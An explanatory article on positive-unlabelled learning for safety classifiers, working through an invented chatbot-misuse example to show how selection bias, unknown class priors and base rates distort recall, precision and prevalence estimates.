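# Training and judging safety classifiers from positive and unlabelled data

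## When a safety classifier has confirmed harmful cases but no confirmed safe ones

Learning from positive and unlabelled data, or PU learning, is a way to build classifiers from confirmed examples of one class and a pool of examples that nobody has checked. Safety teams often have data like this. A bank has some payments that its investigators found to be fraudulent and many millions that no one investigated. A company that runs a chatbot has some conversations in which staff found a user planning an attack, and an enormous log of other conversations. The term dates from the early 2000s, according to Bekker and Davis's survey, *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2020). Most of the applications the survey lists are outside safety, such as medical diagnosis, the search for disease genes and product recommendation.

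### Scores, thresholds and labels

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, here harmful and safe. Most classifiers give each item a score, which is higher the more the item looks like the harmful ones, and then flag every item that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold leaves the scores unchanged but flags more items, both harmful and safe.

A training algorithm sets the scoring rule using examples that people have already marked harmful or safe. Each mark is the example's training label, and the algorithm adjusts the rule until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. Ordinary training needs some examples labelled harmful and some labelled safe.

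Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, describe the case where only one class has confirmed examples. They give every item two variables. The variable y is 1 if the item is positive, meaning it belongs to the class the classifier is meant to find, and 0 if it is negative. The variable s is 1 if the item is labelled and 0 if it is not. Only positives are ever labelled, so an item with s = 1 must be positive. An item with s = 0 may be negative, or it may be a positive that nobody has confirmed.

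Suppose a company holds 1,000,000 chatbot conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. Staff have confirmed 200 of the harmful ones. The other 800 are hidden positives, mixed with 999,000 safe conversations in the unlabelled pool. The class prior, written π (α in Bekker and Davis), is the share of all cases that are truly positive, here 1,000 in 1,000,000, or 0.001. The label frequency, written c, is the share of true positives that staff have confirmed, here 200 in 1,000, or 0.2.

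The company in the example knows neither π nor c. It knows only that it has confirmed 200 harmful conversations in a million, so c × π = 0.0002. If π is 0.001, then c is 0.2. If π is 0.0002, then c is 1 and staff have already found all the harmful conversations. If π is 0.01, then c is 0.02 and 9,800 harmful conversations have not been found. The count alone doesn't determine either number, but if the company learned one, it could calculate the other.

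Labelling the whole pool safe and training in the ordinary way would mislabel the 800 harmful conversations hidden in it, which are four-fifths of all the harmful ones. If the hidden conversations resemble the confirmed ones, the training data would contain four harmful conversations labelled safe for every similar one labelled harmful. The pool is still a nearly perfect sample of safe conversations, because the hidden positives make up only 0.08% of it.

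### Why safety work produces such data

A harmful case enters the record through an event such as a complaint, an investigation or an incident review. A case with no such event may be safe, or it may be harmful without having led to one. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain why user reports on the image-sharing site Pinterest are an incomplete measure of violating content. People under-report many harms, some users do not report content they sought out, and rare categories bring in too few reports for reliable statistics. Across the site's policies, the share of views that went to violating content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

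Detection software does not remove the difficulty. Facebook (2021) reports that when it first published figures on hate speech, its systems had found only 23.6% of the hate speech it removed, and people had found the rest. By 2021 the systems' share was above 97%. Both percentages are shares of removed content, so they describe only confirmed positives. The company warned that the figure "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

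Computer security has the same structure. Known attacks form the positive class and all other traffic stays unlabelled, partly because analysts receive far more alerts than they can investigate. Dilworth and Gudla (2024), in *Applications of Positive Unlabeled (PU) and Negative Unlabeled (NU) Learning in Cybersecurity*, collect work that applies PU learning to phishing emails, malicious web addresses and domain names, compromised machines, malicious network traffic and software flaws. They call the field underexplored, and for many of the areas they cover, such as access management and staff training, they propose uses but cite no working system. The unsolved problems they list include methods that are slow for live traffic and models trained on past attacks that stay fixed while attackers change tactics. Their general training formula penalises a classifier for flagging any unlabelled item,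 including hidden positives, which amounts to the shortcut of declaring the pool safe.

Misuse of language models may be the hardest of these cases, since a user who gets the help he wanted has no reason to complain. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes two ways the company learns of violations, its own detection systems and reports from users. When detection fails, user reports are little help. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging, so reviewers received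 nothing from those eleven months, and the lack of flagged exchanges was not evidence that the traffic was safe.

Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every human turn from the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Staff read the 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is somewhat reassuring, but only Claude Sonnet 5 has judged the transcripts it did not flag, so in PU learning terms they are still unlabelled.

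A few companies publish estimates of how rare harmful or worrying cases are. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07–0.08% of content views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content 0.20–0.21%. Meta estimates these shares by labelling a sample of the content people see (Facebook, 2019), and YouTube uses the same method to estimate views of violating videos in Google's *Transparency Report*. For chatbots, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These are signs of distress, not misuse, and OpenAI cautions that small changes in how it measures such rare events can change the numbers a lot. The invented example's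 0.1% is within the range of these published figures.

Other official numbers can be mistaken for rates of harm. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, but this number measures enforcement and depends on how hard the company looked. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) puts fraud at about 0.002% of the money moved in European payments in 2024. The share of payments that were fraudulent could be higher or lower.

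### Neighbouring kinds of learning

In supervised learning, every training example has a label. Semi-supervised learning adds unlabelled examples but still needs some labelled examples of each class. If a team has even a modest random sample in which each case is labelled harmful or safe, it can directly estimate how many cases are harmful and how often its classifier errs, but it can't estimate either directly from positive and unlabelled (PU) data.

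One-class classification uses examples of a single class and no unlabelled pool. If many of the 200 confirmed conversations mention laboratory chemicals, a one-class method may well treat talk of chemicals as a sign of harm, because it has no other conversations for comparison. The unlabelled pool would include thousands of conversations about chemistry homework. Bekker and Davis note that a region where unlabelled cases are dense and confirmed ones sparse is probably negative, provided that the confirmed cases are a fair sample of all positives.

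Anomaly detection in security often starts instead with examples of normal behaviour and looks for departures from it. If an unlabelled pool is added, this is also PU learning, but "positive" means safe. For example, *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats verified-safe runs of AI agents as the positives and a monitor's alarms as the unlabelled pool. In this section, "positive" means harmful unless otherwise stated.

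The company could also confirm some safe conversations. Someone who read 1,000 conversations chosen at random from the invented million would find, on average, 999 safe ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* that a team with some negative examples can use supervised methods, which can greatly improve the result. Elkan and Noto faced a harder case with a database of proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. A biologist asked for examples of proteins that are not involved can only answer "all other proteins", and some of those belong in the database.

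But most of those 999 would be recipes, essays and computer code, which any classifier would pass anyway. The useful safe examples are conversations that look harmful, and a random sample contains few of them. Ban appeals supply some. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans out of 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and many of those accounts were presumably innocent. However, these examples come only from banned users who appealed. Confirmed safe cases are therefore lacking mostly because of the cost of review and where people have looked. A team that can afford to review a well-chosen sample should do so, and use PU methods on the conversations left unread.

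### One sample or two

PU data arise in two ways, and the difference affects the arithmetic. In the one-sample setting, which Bekker and Davis call the single-training-set scenario, someone picks out some of the positives from a single set of cases. The invented example is one-sample, because the 200 confirmed conversations came from the same million as the rest. In the two-sample setting, also called case-control, the positives and the unlabelled cases are drawn separately. For example, the company might take 200 harmful conversations from an archive of past incidents and draw 1,000,000 new conversations from its traffic.

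The pools differ in composition. The fresh draw of a million contains about 1,000 harmful conversations, so its share of positives is π itself, 0.001. In the one-sample case staff have already taken 200 positives out, which leaves 800 in 999,800, or about 0.0008. Wang and colleagues give the general formula for the share that remains:

(1 − c)π / (1 − cπ)

The gap amounts to a fifth of the harmful cases, though it is a small fraction of the pool. Many training methods use the share of positives in the pool as an input, and their derivations assume the two-sample setting. Wang and colleagues found that these methods perform much worse on one-sample data unless the user corrects for the difference, and that published comparisons of PU methods have generally omitted the correction. Bekker and Davis advise checking which setting a piece of software assumes before trusting its output.

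One-sample data also carry more information. The fraction of cases with a label, 200 in a million, depends on the company's traffic and its reviewers, and it relates π to c. In the two-sample setting, the number of confirmed cases reflects only how many someone chose to put in the file, so it doesn't indicate how common harm is. Elkan and Noto show how to estimate π from one-sample data if the labelled positives are a random selection of all positives, and they cite a proof that two-sample data leave π undetermined under the same assumption. Later methods estimate π from two-sample data by adding assumptions about how far the two classes overlap.

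Elkan and Noto's own experiment shows how the two-sample kind of data arises in practice. They took 2,453 records from the specialised protein database as positives and, separately, 4,906 random records from a general one as the unlabelled set. Domain knowledge suggested that perhaps 10% of the unlabelled records were positive. Elkan and Noto had checked them all by hand in earlier work and found 348 positives, about 7%, but few safety teams have an unlabelled pool small enough to check this way.

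### Recall, false positives and precision

Suppose the company trains a classifier and sets a threshold, and an observer knows the true class of every conversation. The observer can then calculate three measures. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of positive conversations that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of negative conversations that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are positive. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, the million conversations divide as follows.

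| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Safe | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,890 flags, only 900 are correct, so precision is about 8%, even though the classifier catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags only 1% of safe ones. Safe conversations outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even a 1% error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. Overall accuracy, the share of all conversations classified correctly, does not reveal this problem. It is 99.0% here, while a program that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

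Precision therefore depends on the traffic as much as on the classifier. In symbols, with R for recall and F for the false positive rate:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

On a test set where half the conversations are harmful, the same classifier would have about 99% precision. When π is 0.01, precision falls to 48%. When π is 0.0001, the share of ChatGPT messages in which OpenAI sees possible signs of psychosis or mania, precision falls below 1%. OpenAI compares this to medical testing, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones if a disease affects one person in 10,000.

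Better recall would barely improve precision. A classifier that caught all 1,000 harmful conversations at the same false positive rate would raise 10,990 flags and reach a precision of 9%. To make half the flags correct at 90% recall, the company would have to cut the false positive rate to 0.09%, less than a tenth of what it was. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) likewise argues that, on reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in the performance of systems that detect computer break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm without considering how rare the event is. Dobi and colleagues met the same problem when they used a language model to label a sample of content. Where 0.1% of views go to violating content, about half the detections from a labeller with a false positive rate of only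 0.1% are wrong.

Precision can be high even when harm is rare. Meta reports that about 91% of its enforcement on Facebook was correct at the end of the first half of 2026. That figure covers all of its enforcement, not just one classifier's flags, but it suggests what is attainable. In the invented example, a classifier with 90% recall could wrongly flag only about 89 safe conversations, roughly one in 11,000, if it were to reach 91% precision. A classifier with high precision can still miss most of the harm, because unflagged cases don't affect precision.

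Without an all-knowing observer, the company in the example can still fill in the bottom row of the table by counting its flags. It can also count how many of its 200 confirmed harmful conversations were flagged. If the classifier caught 180 of them, it caught 90% of the confirmed cases. Its recall on all harmful conversations is also 90% only if it caught 720 of the 800 hidden ones, and whether it did depends on how the 200 were found.

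## Establishing how the confirmed cases were selected

The 200 confirmed conversations would be a fair sample of the 1,000 harmful ones if they came from a random audit in which staff read one conversation in five and recorded the harmful ones. Each harmful conversation would then have had the same chance, 0.2, of being recorded. Elkan and Noto call this condition "selected completely at random", or SCAR. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) describes it as the most widely used and most restrictive constraint in PU learning.

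Few safety teams have data that meet the SCAR assumption. To confirm 200 harmful conversations by random audit, staff would have to read about 200,000 conversations, and they would find some 199,800 safe ones along the way. The company would have only positive and unlabelled data if it discarded those safe verdicts. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives a similar example, in which doctors test both ill and healthy patients but may store only the positive results. Even with a random audit, the data would meet SCAR only if reviewers overlooked disguised harm no more often than obvious harm.

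### How harmful cases come to light

When confirmed cases come from anywhere else, some kinds of harm usually have a better chance of confirmation than others. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, call that chance the propensity, a term they take from causal inference:

e(x) = Pr(s = 1 | y = 1, x)

The symbol x stands for the features of a case, such as the words, length and language of a conversation. Under SCAR, the propensity is the same for every positive and equals the label frequency c. Under the weaker assumption of "selected at random" (SAR), the propensity may vary, but only with features that the data contain. Cases caught by an existing keyword filter roughly fit SAR, because the filter passes conversations to staff based on their words, which the company has.

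Selection is harder to establish for cases that come from user reports. The chance of a report depends partly on topic and language, but also on whether the person who saw the material was upset by it and knew where to complain, and the text may show neither. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, write that when selection depends on unobserved features like these, modelling it is impossible unless the missing variables become available. That may be too strong. Cases with the same recorded features still have an average probability of being reported, and knowing it would be enough to correct a classifier's figures, but nobody knows it.

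Sometimes the confirmed positives come from a different distribution from the harm that the classifier has to find. Red-team prompts, for example, may look nothing like what real attackers write. Old cases have a similar problem when adversaries change tactics, because a fair sample of last year's fraud may contain no example of this year's. There is then no propensity to correct for, because the confirmed cases were not selected from the traffic that the classifier will judge.

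A company can often tell which of these situations it is in if it records how each confirmed case arrived. For cases that staff sampled, it should also record the sampling rate. Bekker and Davis point out that an organisation with a fixed protocol, such as a hospital's rules on whom to test, already knows its propensities.

### Why SCAR preserves the ranking

Suppose the company trains an ordinary classifier to tell confirmed conversations from unlabelled ones. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, its score for a conversation is Pr(s = 1 | x), the probability that a conversation with those features has a label. The company wants Pr(y = 1 | x), the probability that it is harmful. Elkan and Noto derive the relation between the two. Only positives have labels, so a labelled conversation is always both positive and labelled:

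Pr(s = 1 | x) = Pr(y = 1 and s = 1 | x) = Pr(y = 1 | x) × Pr(s = 1 | y = 1, x)

Under SCAR the last factor is c whatever the features, which gives:

Pr(s = 1 | x) = c × Pr(y = 1 | x)

With c at 0.2, a conversation that is 90% likely to be harmful gets a label score of 0.18, and one that is 50% likely gets 0.10. Every score shrinks by the same factor, so the order stays the same. A team can therefore rank conversations for review without knowing c, but needs c to convert the label scores into probabilities of harm. No label score can exceed c, so a default threshold of 0.5 would flag nothing here. The equivalent threshold is 0.5 × c, or 0.1.

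### When some harm is easier to confirm

Without SCAR the last factor is the propensity:

Pr(s = 1 | x) = e(x) × Pr(y = 1 | x)

Suppose 500 of the 1,000 harmful conversations are in English and 500 are in other languages. Most of the company's reviewers read only English, so they confirm each English conversation with probability 0.36 and each of the others with probability 0.04. The average probability is still 0.2.

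An English conversation that is 50% likely to be harmful gets a label score of 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18. A conversation in another language that is 90% likely to be harmful gets 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036. The classifier ranks the English conversation first, with a score five times as high, although it is less likely to be harmful. Any English conversation that is more than one-ninth likely to be harmful outranks every conversation in another language, including those that are certain to be harmful. More data of the same sort would not help, because these scores are the correct probabilities of having a label.

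Biased selection can still leave the ranking of cases correct. Bekker and colleagues describe earlier work which assumes that a positive is less likely to be labelled the more it resembles a negative. If the propensity depends only on how likely a case is to be harmful, and rises with it, then the label score rises too and still ranks cases correctly, but dividing it by c no longer gives the right probabilities. The ranking goes wrong when confirmation depends on something else, such as language.

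Biased selection also distorts the company's measurements. On average, staff confirm 180 conversations of kind A and 20 of kind B. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) gives the general rule that a type of case's share of the labelled positives is e(x)/c times its share of all positives. The ratio is 1.8 for kind A and 0.2 for kind B, so kind A makes up 90% of the confirmed cases but half of all positives. Suppose the classifier, having learned mostly from English, catches 95% of kind A and 30% of kind B.

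| | Kind A | Kind B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Harmful and caught | 475 | 150 | 625 |
| Confirmed | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Confirmed and caught | 171 | 6 | 177 |

The company measures a recall of 88.5%, because its classifier catches 177 of the 200 confirmed cases, but the true recall is 62.5%. Among the 800 hidden positives, which the company still needs to find, recall is 56%. Splitting the confirmed cases by language would reveal a weakness, since the classifier catches only 6 of the 20 in kind B, but the company could not tell from the split alone how much of the total harm is kind B.

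### Weighting by the inverse of the propensity

If the company knows the propensities, it can undo the distortion. A confirmed case with propensity e stands, on average, for 1/e harmful cases. Each confirmed case of kind A therefore counts as about 2.8 and each of kind B as 25:

harmful: 180/0.36 + 20/0.04 = 500 + 500 = 1,000

caught: 171/0.36 + 6/0.04 = 475 + 150 = 625

The estimated recall of 62.5% is correct, but 20 cases make up half of its weight. If the classifier had caught one more of them, the estimate would have been 2.5 percentage points higher.

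The estimate also depends on accurate propensities. If the company wrongly believed that kind B had a propensity of 0.08, it would count only 250 harmful conversations of that kind and estimate recall at 73%. Weighting cannot account for harmful conversations that had no chance of being confirmed. Suppose the reviewers read Spanish but no other foreign language, so all 20 confirmed cases of kind B are in Spanish. If the classifier catches 30% of the 250 harmful Spanish conversations and none of the 250 in other foreign languages, true recall is 55%, but the weighted estimate is still 62.5%.

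Bekker and colleagues use the same weights in training. A confirmed case of kind B enters the training data once as a positive with weight 25 and once as a negative with weight −24. The negative weight cancels the effect of the 24 similar positives that are probably in the pool, where the algorithm treats them as safe. The expected training error equals the error that full labels would give if the propensities are correct. Otherwise, the distortion from each positive is proportional to 1 − e/ê, where e is the true propensity and ê is the estimate. An estimate of half the true value therefore distorts training twice as much as an estimate of double the true value.

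### Estimating propensities from the data

Often nobody knows the propensities, and the labels alone are not enough to estimate them. If staff have confirmed few cases among conversations of some type, those conversations may rarely be harmful, or staff may be bad at finding the harmful ones. To separate the two explanations, Bekker and colleagues assume that the propensity depends on fewer features than the class does, and their method requires the user to specify those features. In the example, the propensity would depend only on language, while harmfulness could depend on everything in the conversation.

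SCAR then holds within each language, so the company could treat each language as a separate SCAR problem. It would still need another assumption, because even under SCAR the labels alone do not determine π or c. Bekker and Davis assume that some recognisable type of case is always positive, which they call local certainty. In their example, the task is to find commercial web pages, and any page with a "buy" button is commercial. For chatbot misuse, the company would need to identify a type of conversation in each language that is always harmful, which may be hard for requests that have innocent uses.

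Solving the problems separately wastes data, and it fails if a feature that affects the propensity is continuous. Bekker and colleagues instead fit two models together by expectation-maximisation, a general technique for data with missing values. One model estimates f, the probability that a case is positive, and the other estimates e. The method starts from a classifier that treats the whole pool as negative, and then repeats three steps until the results settle:

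1. For each unlabelled case, calculate the probability that it is a hidden positive, which is f(1 − e)/(1 − fe).
2. Retrain the classifier with every unlabelled case entered twice, once as a positive with that probability as its weight and once as a negative with the remaining weight. Confirmed cases count fully as positives.
3. Retrain the propensity model to predict which cases have labels, giving each case a weight equal to its probability of being positive.

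For example, the classifier might rate two unlabelled conversations, one in English and one in another language, as 50% likely to be harmful before it considers the missing label. The first step lowers the probability to 39% for the English conversation, which has a propensity of 0.36. It lowers the other only to 49%, because staff would probably not have confirmed that conversation even if it were harmful.

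In tests on eight standard datasets, the method ranked cases significantly better than two methods that assume SCAR, and better than treating the unlabelled pool as negative. Treating the pool as negative sometimes beat the SCAR methods. The SCAR methods aim to call the right share of cases positive, so when they pick the wrong region they produce false alarms as well as misses.

The test conditions favoured the method. The researchers created the selection bias themselves, with propensities between 0.2 and 0.8, and supplied the method with the list of features that caused it. Positives made up 11% to 55% of the data, compared with 0.1% in the chatbot example. The researchers report that the method recovered the propensities accurately, with a mean squared error below 0.1 on every dataset but one. That figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because guessing 0.5 every time would give an error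 of at most 0.09 on propensities in that range. Their report that the errors were often very close to zero is better evidence.

The models can also converge to a useless solution in which the propensity is 1 everywhere, so every unlabelled case is negative and a classifier that predicts the labels fits the data perfectly. Bekker and Davis guard against this by shrinking the estimated propensities in every round. *PUe* (2026) warns that propensity estimates from this line of work can be too low, or collapse to nearly 1 for labelled cases and nearly 0 for unlabelled ones.

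### Testing whether SCAR holds

A team might hope to check whether SCAR holds before taking on all this, because the simpler methods are worth keeping where they apply. In a comparison by Teisseyre and colleagues on data that satisfied SCAR, a SCAR method was faster than a SAR method on all seven datasets and more accurate on four.

Their test relies on the fact that SCAR holds exactly when the labelled cases have the same feature distribution as all positives. Nobody can observe all the positives, so the test uses a guessed set. In the running example, the company would train a classifier to separate confirmed from unlabelled conversations and rank the pool by score. If it believed π to be 0.001, it would add the 800 highest-scoring conversations to the 200 confirmed ones, making a guessed set of 1,000 positives. It would then draw a random sample from that set, picking each member with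 probability 0.2, and measure how much the sample's features differ from those of the whole set. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how large a difference chance produces. If the 200 confirmed conversations differ from the guessed set by more than 95% of the random samples do, the company would reject SCAR.

Teisseyre and colleagues tried four measures of difference and recommend the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares the two distributions one feature at a time. When SCAR held, the test kept false rejections within the intended 5% on all seven datasets. It detected bias much less consistently. When a single feature determined the propensity, it detected the weaker of two biases in 24% to 100% of trials, depending on the dataset. On one dataset, when a combination of features determined the propensity, it detected the weaker bias in 6% of trials and the stronger in 30%.

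The guessed set is the test's weak point. Building it requires π, which the company does not know. If the company overestimates π, safe conversations enter the set and the test often wrongly rejects SCAR. The ranking also comes from the biased labels, and the proof that it puts the most likely positives first assumes SCAR. In the two-kinds example, no conversation of kind B can score above 0.04, so the top 800 could be mostly English. The guessed set would then look much like the confirmed cases, and the test could pass even though most of kind B ranked below the top 800. A pass is therefore weak evidence for SCAR. A rejection is more informative if π is about right, but it doesn't show whether the recorded features explain the selection.

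### Splitting the confirmed cases into groups

Kumar and Lambert (2024), in *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)*, aim to estimate the share of positives in the pool when selection is biased. They divide the confirmed positives into groups and assume SCAR only within each group. They use "not at random" for any propensity that varies, so the term includes what Bekker and colleagues call SAR.

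The two-kinds example shows why grouping can help. A SCAR method assumes that the hidden positives, like the confirmed ones, are 90% kind A and 10% kind B. The pool contains only 320 hidden positives of kind A, so at most about 356 hidden positives (320 of kind A and 36 of kind B) fit that mixture, but the true number is 800. If the company estimated each kind separately, it could in ideal conditions get the correct counts of 320 for kind A and 480 for kind B.

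PULSNAR finds the groups automatically. It trains a classifier to separate confirmed from unlabelled cases, records how much each feature contributed, and clusters the confirmed cases on the features that mattered. It then compares each cluster with the whole pool, using an estimator that assumes SCAR, and adds up the estimates. In a 2023 preprint, Kumar and Lambert tested this on artificial data with five kinds of positive, equally common among the labelled cases but in the ratio 1:2:4:8:16 among the unlabelled positives. Only PULSNAR came close to the true share of positives in the pool at every level tested, from 1% to 50%.

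The method needs confirmed examples of every kind of hidden positive, and tends to underestimate the number of hidden positives if one kind has none. It can also overestimate that number, because the clustering procedure always returns at least two groups. When the data satisfy SCAR, those groups can be nearly identical, and the method can count the same hidden positives twice. The user therefore has to know in advance whether selection was biased.

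The choice of assumption can greatly change the estimate. In *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans’ Electronic Health Records*, Kumar, Viszolay and colleagues (2026) studied 1,329,120 US veterans, of whom 1.85% had a diagnostic code for self-harm. Assuming SCAR, they estimated that 3.47% had harmed themselves. Using PULSNAR instead, they estimated 10.46%, three times as high. Reviewers then read the charts of 97 veterans without a code and found self-harm in 39, compared with the 48 or so implied by PULSNAR's probabilities. Kumar and colleagues lowered all the probabilities to match, which reduced the estimate to 7.91%. This correction is uncertain because they took one chart from each one-point band of probability, regardless of how many veterans the band contained. Still, the chart review provided evidence about the uncoded veterans that no PU method could have extracted from the codes.

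### Positives from a different distribution

Grouping and weighting both fail when the harm to be found has no counterpart among the confirmed cases. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) shows that learning is still possible if the team has two unlabelled pools, an old one whose positives resemble the confirmed cases and a new one from the traffic the classifier will face. The negatives must have the same distribution in both pools, and the team must know the share of positives in each. If positives and negatives both change arbitrarily, learning is impossible without more data or further assumptions.

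Suppose fraudsters adopt new methods between 2025 and 2026. A bank can use its confirmed fraud from 2025 to estimate the probability that each payment made that year was legitimate. Weighted by those probabilities, the 2025 payments act as a sample of legitimate payments. The bank then trains a second classifier to separate that sample from the unlabelled payments of 2026. If legitimate payments have not changed, anything new in the 2026 payments must be fraud.

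Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The negatives were 0 and 2, the confirmed positives were 1 and 3, and the positives to be found were 5 and 7. Their best method misclassified 3.1% of the images, while a standard PU method misclassified 30.9%. They also trained on email from 2005 and tested on email from 2007. Legitimate email had changed too, which violated their assumption, and the same method misclassified 25% to 29% of messages. The standard method misclassified about 41%, and a classifier trained with labels for the new email misclassified 0.6%. The standard method did better than theirs on data without a shift, so a team needs a reason to expect a shift before it uses this approach.

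Half of the 2007 test email was spam, but in the chatbot example 99.9% of the new pool would be safe, which makes the condition on negatives very hard to meet. If 0.1% of the safe conversations changed, perhaps because schools set a new chemistry assignment, the change would be as large as all the harm in the pool, and the method could count it as harm. Red-team prompts raise a different problem. The first step needs an unlabelled pool whose harmful conversations resemble the prompts, and the company may not have one.

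## Estimating how common harmful cases are

The company in the example knows that c × π = 0.0002, but most of its next steps require knowing c and π separately. If π is 0.001, 800 harmful conversations remain to be found, and a conversation with a label score of 0.05 has a 25% chance of being harmful. If π is 0.003, 2,800 remain, and the same score means a 75% chance. Many training methods and the formula for precision also require π.

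### Why the labels leave the rate open

Bekker and Davis call estimating the prior an ill-defined problem even under SCAR, because a small number of labels can mean either that harm is rare or that detection is poor.

Dual-use questions, which have both innocent and harmful uses, show how it arises. A toxicologist, a novelist and a poisoner may all ask how a certain poison works, in much the same words. What separates them is intent, and the text may not show it. Write P for the distribution of harmful conversations and N for the distribution of safe ones. The company's traffic as a whole is then a mixture:

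F = πP + (1 − π)N

Suppose that a fraction β of the safe conversations looks exactly like the harmful ones, and call the distribution of the other safe conversations Q. Then N = βP + (1 − β)Q, and substituting this into the first equation gives:

F = [π + (1 − π)β]P + (1 − π)(1 − β)Q

Suppose a share π of traffic follows P, the distribution of harmful cases, and a fraction β of the remaining, harmless traffic also follows P. The same traffic can then be described as a mixture with a larger share of P, π + (1 − π)β. Traffic and some examples of P are not enough to tell which description is right, because every prior (the assumed share of harmful cases) from π to π + (1 − π)β fits them equally well. If π is 0.001 and β is 0.002, the upper end is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.002, or about 0.003.

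In the invented example of a million conversations, that β gives 1,998 safe conversations that read just like the 1,000 harmful ones. Staff have confirmed 200 of these 2,998 as harmful. From the data alone, those 200 could be a fifth of 1,000 harmful conversations or about a fifteenth of 2,998, and more data of the same kind would not show which.

Lower priors also fit the data. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) shows that moving part of P into the "safe" distribution gives another valid description of the same data. In the example, the prior must be at least 0.0002 because staff have already confirmed 200 harmful conversations, so any prior from 0.0002 to 0.003 is possible. The data determine only the upper limit, which is the largest share of the traffic that could have the same distribution as the confirmed cases.

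### Assumptions that settle it

Estimators of the prior generally return the highest value in the range and rely on an assumption under which that value is correct. Bekker and colleagues observe that the usual assumptions all attribute as many missing labels as possible to a low label frequency. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) describes the same choice as preferring the prior that makes the two classes as different as possible.

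The strongest assumption is separability, under which no safe conversation looks like any harmful one. A weaker assumption is that some region contains only positive cases, like the web pages with a "buy" button. Under SCAR, the share of that region's conversations that are labelled equals c. If the region held 100 conversations and staff had labelled 20 of them as harmful, c would be 0.2.

Irreducibility is an even weaker assumption. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) defines it as the requirement that the negative distribution not be a mixture containing the positive one, so β must be zero. Safe conversations may then resemble every kind of harmful conversation, but for any factor, however large, there must be some kind in which harmful conversations outnumber safe ones by at least that factor. An estimator that relies only on this assumption can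 converge to the true prior arbitrarily slowly as data accumulate.

In the dual-use example, all three assumptions are false, and an estimator that relies on any of them would return about 0.003 however much data it had. The assumptions may hold better in real traffic. Some users state that they want to hurt someone, and those conversations might serve as a purely positive region, apart from the ones where the speaker is a character in a story. But staff probably confirm such blatant cases more often than others. If they confirm half of the blatant cases and a fifth of all harmful ones, the estimate of c from this region would be 0.5 instead of 0.2, and the company would estimate π at 0.0004, less than half its true value.

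The company can replace the assumption by measuring s, the highest share of positives in any type of case. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) proves that the true prior equals the top of the range multiplied by s. In the dual-use example, the top of the range is 0.003 and s is 1,000 in 2,998, or about a third, so the prior is about 0.001. To measure s, the company would have to investigate a sample of the ambiguous conversations using account histories or anything else that reveals intent.

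### Averaging the scores of held-out positives

Elkan and Noto estimate c first. The company would randomly set aside half of its confirmed conversations and half of the rest. It would train a classifier on the remainder to predict which conversations have labels, and then average the classifier's scores on the 100 confirmed conversations it set aside. That average is the estimate of c, and dividing 0.0002 by it gives the estimate of π.

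Under SCAR, a conversation's label score is its probability of being harmful times c, the probability that a harmful conversation is labelled. Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging the scores of confirmed harmful cases. Their proof sets the probability of harm to 1 for each of these cases, because someone has checked it. However, the score depends only on a conversation's features, so the probability that matters is the share of conversations with those features that are harmful. If some safe conversations have the same features as confirmed cases, the average is below c, and the estimate of π, the proportion of all conversations that are harmful, is too high. The method therefore requires harmful and safe conversations to be separable by their features, an assumption missing from the proof.

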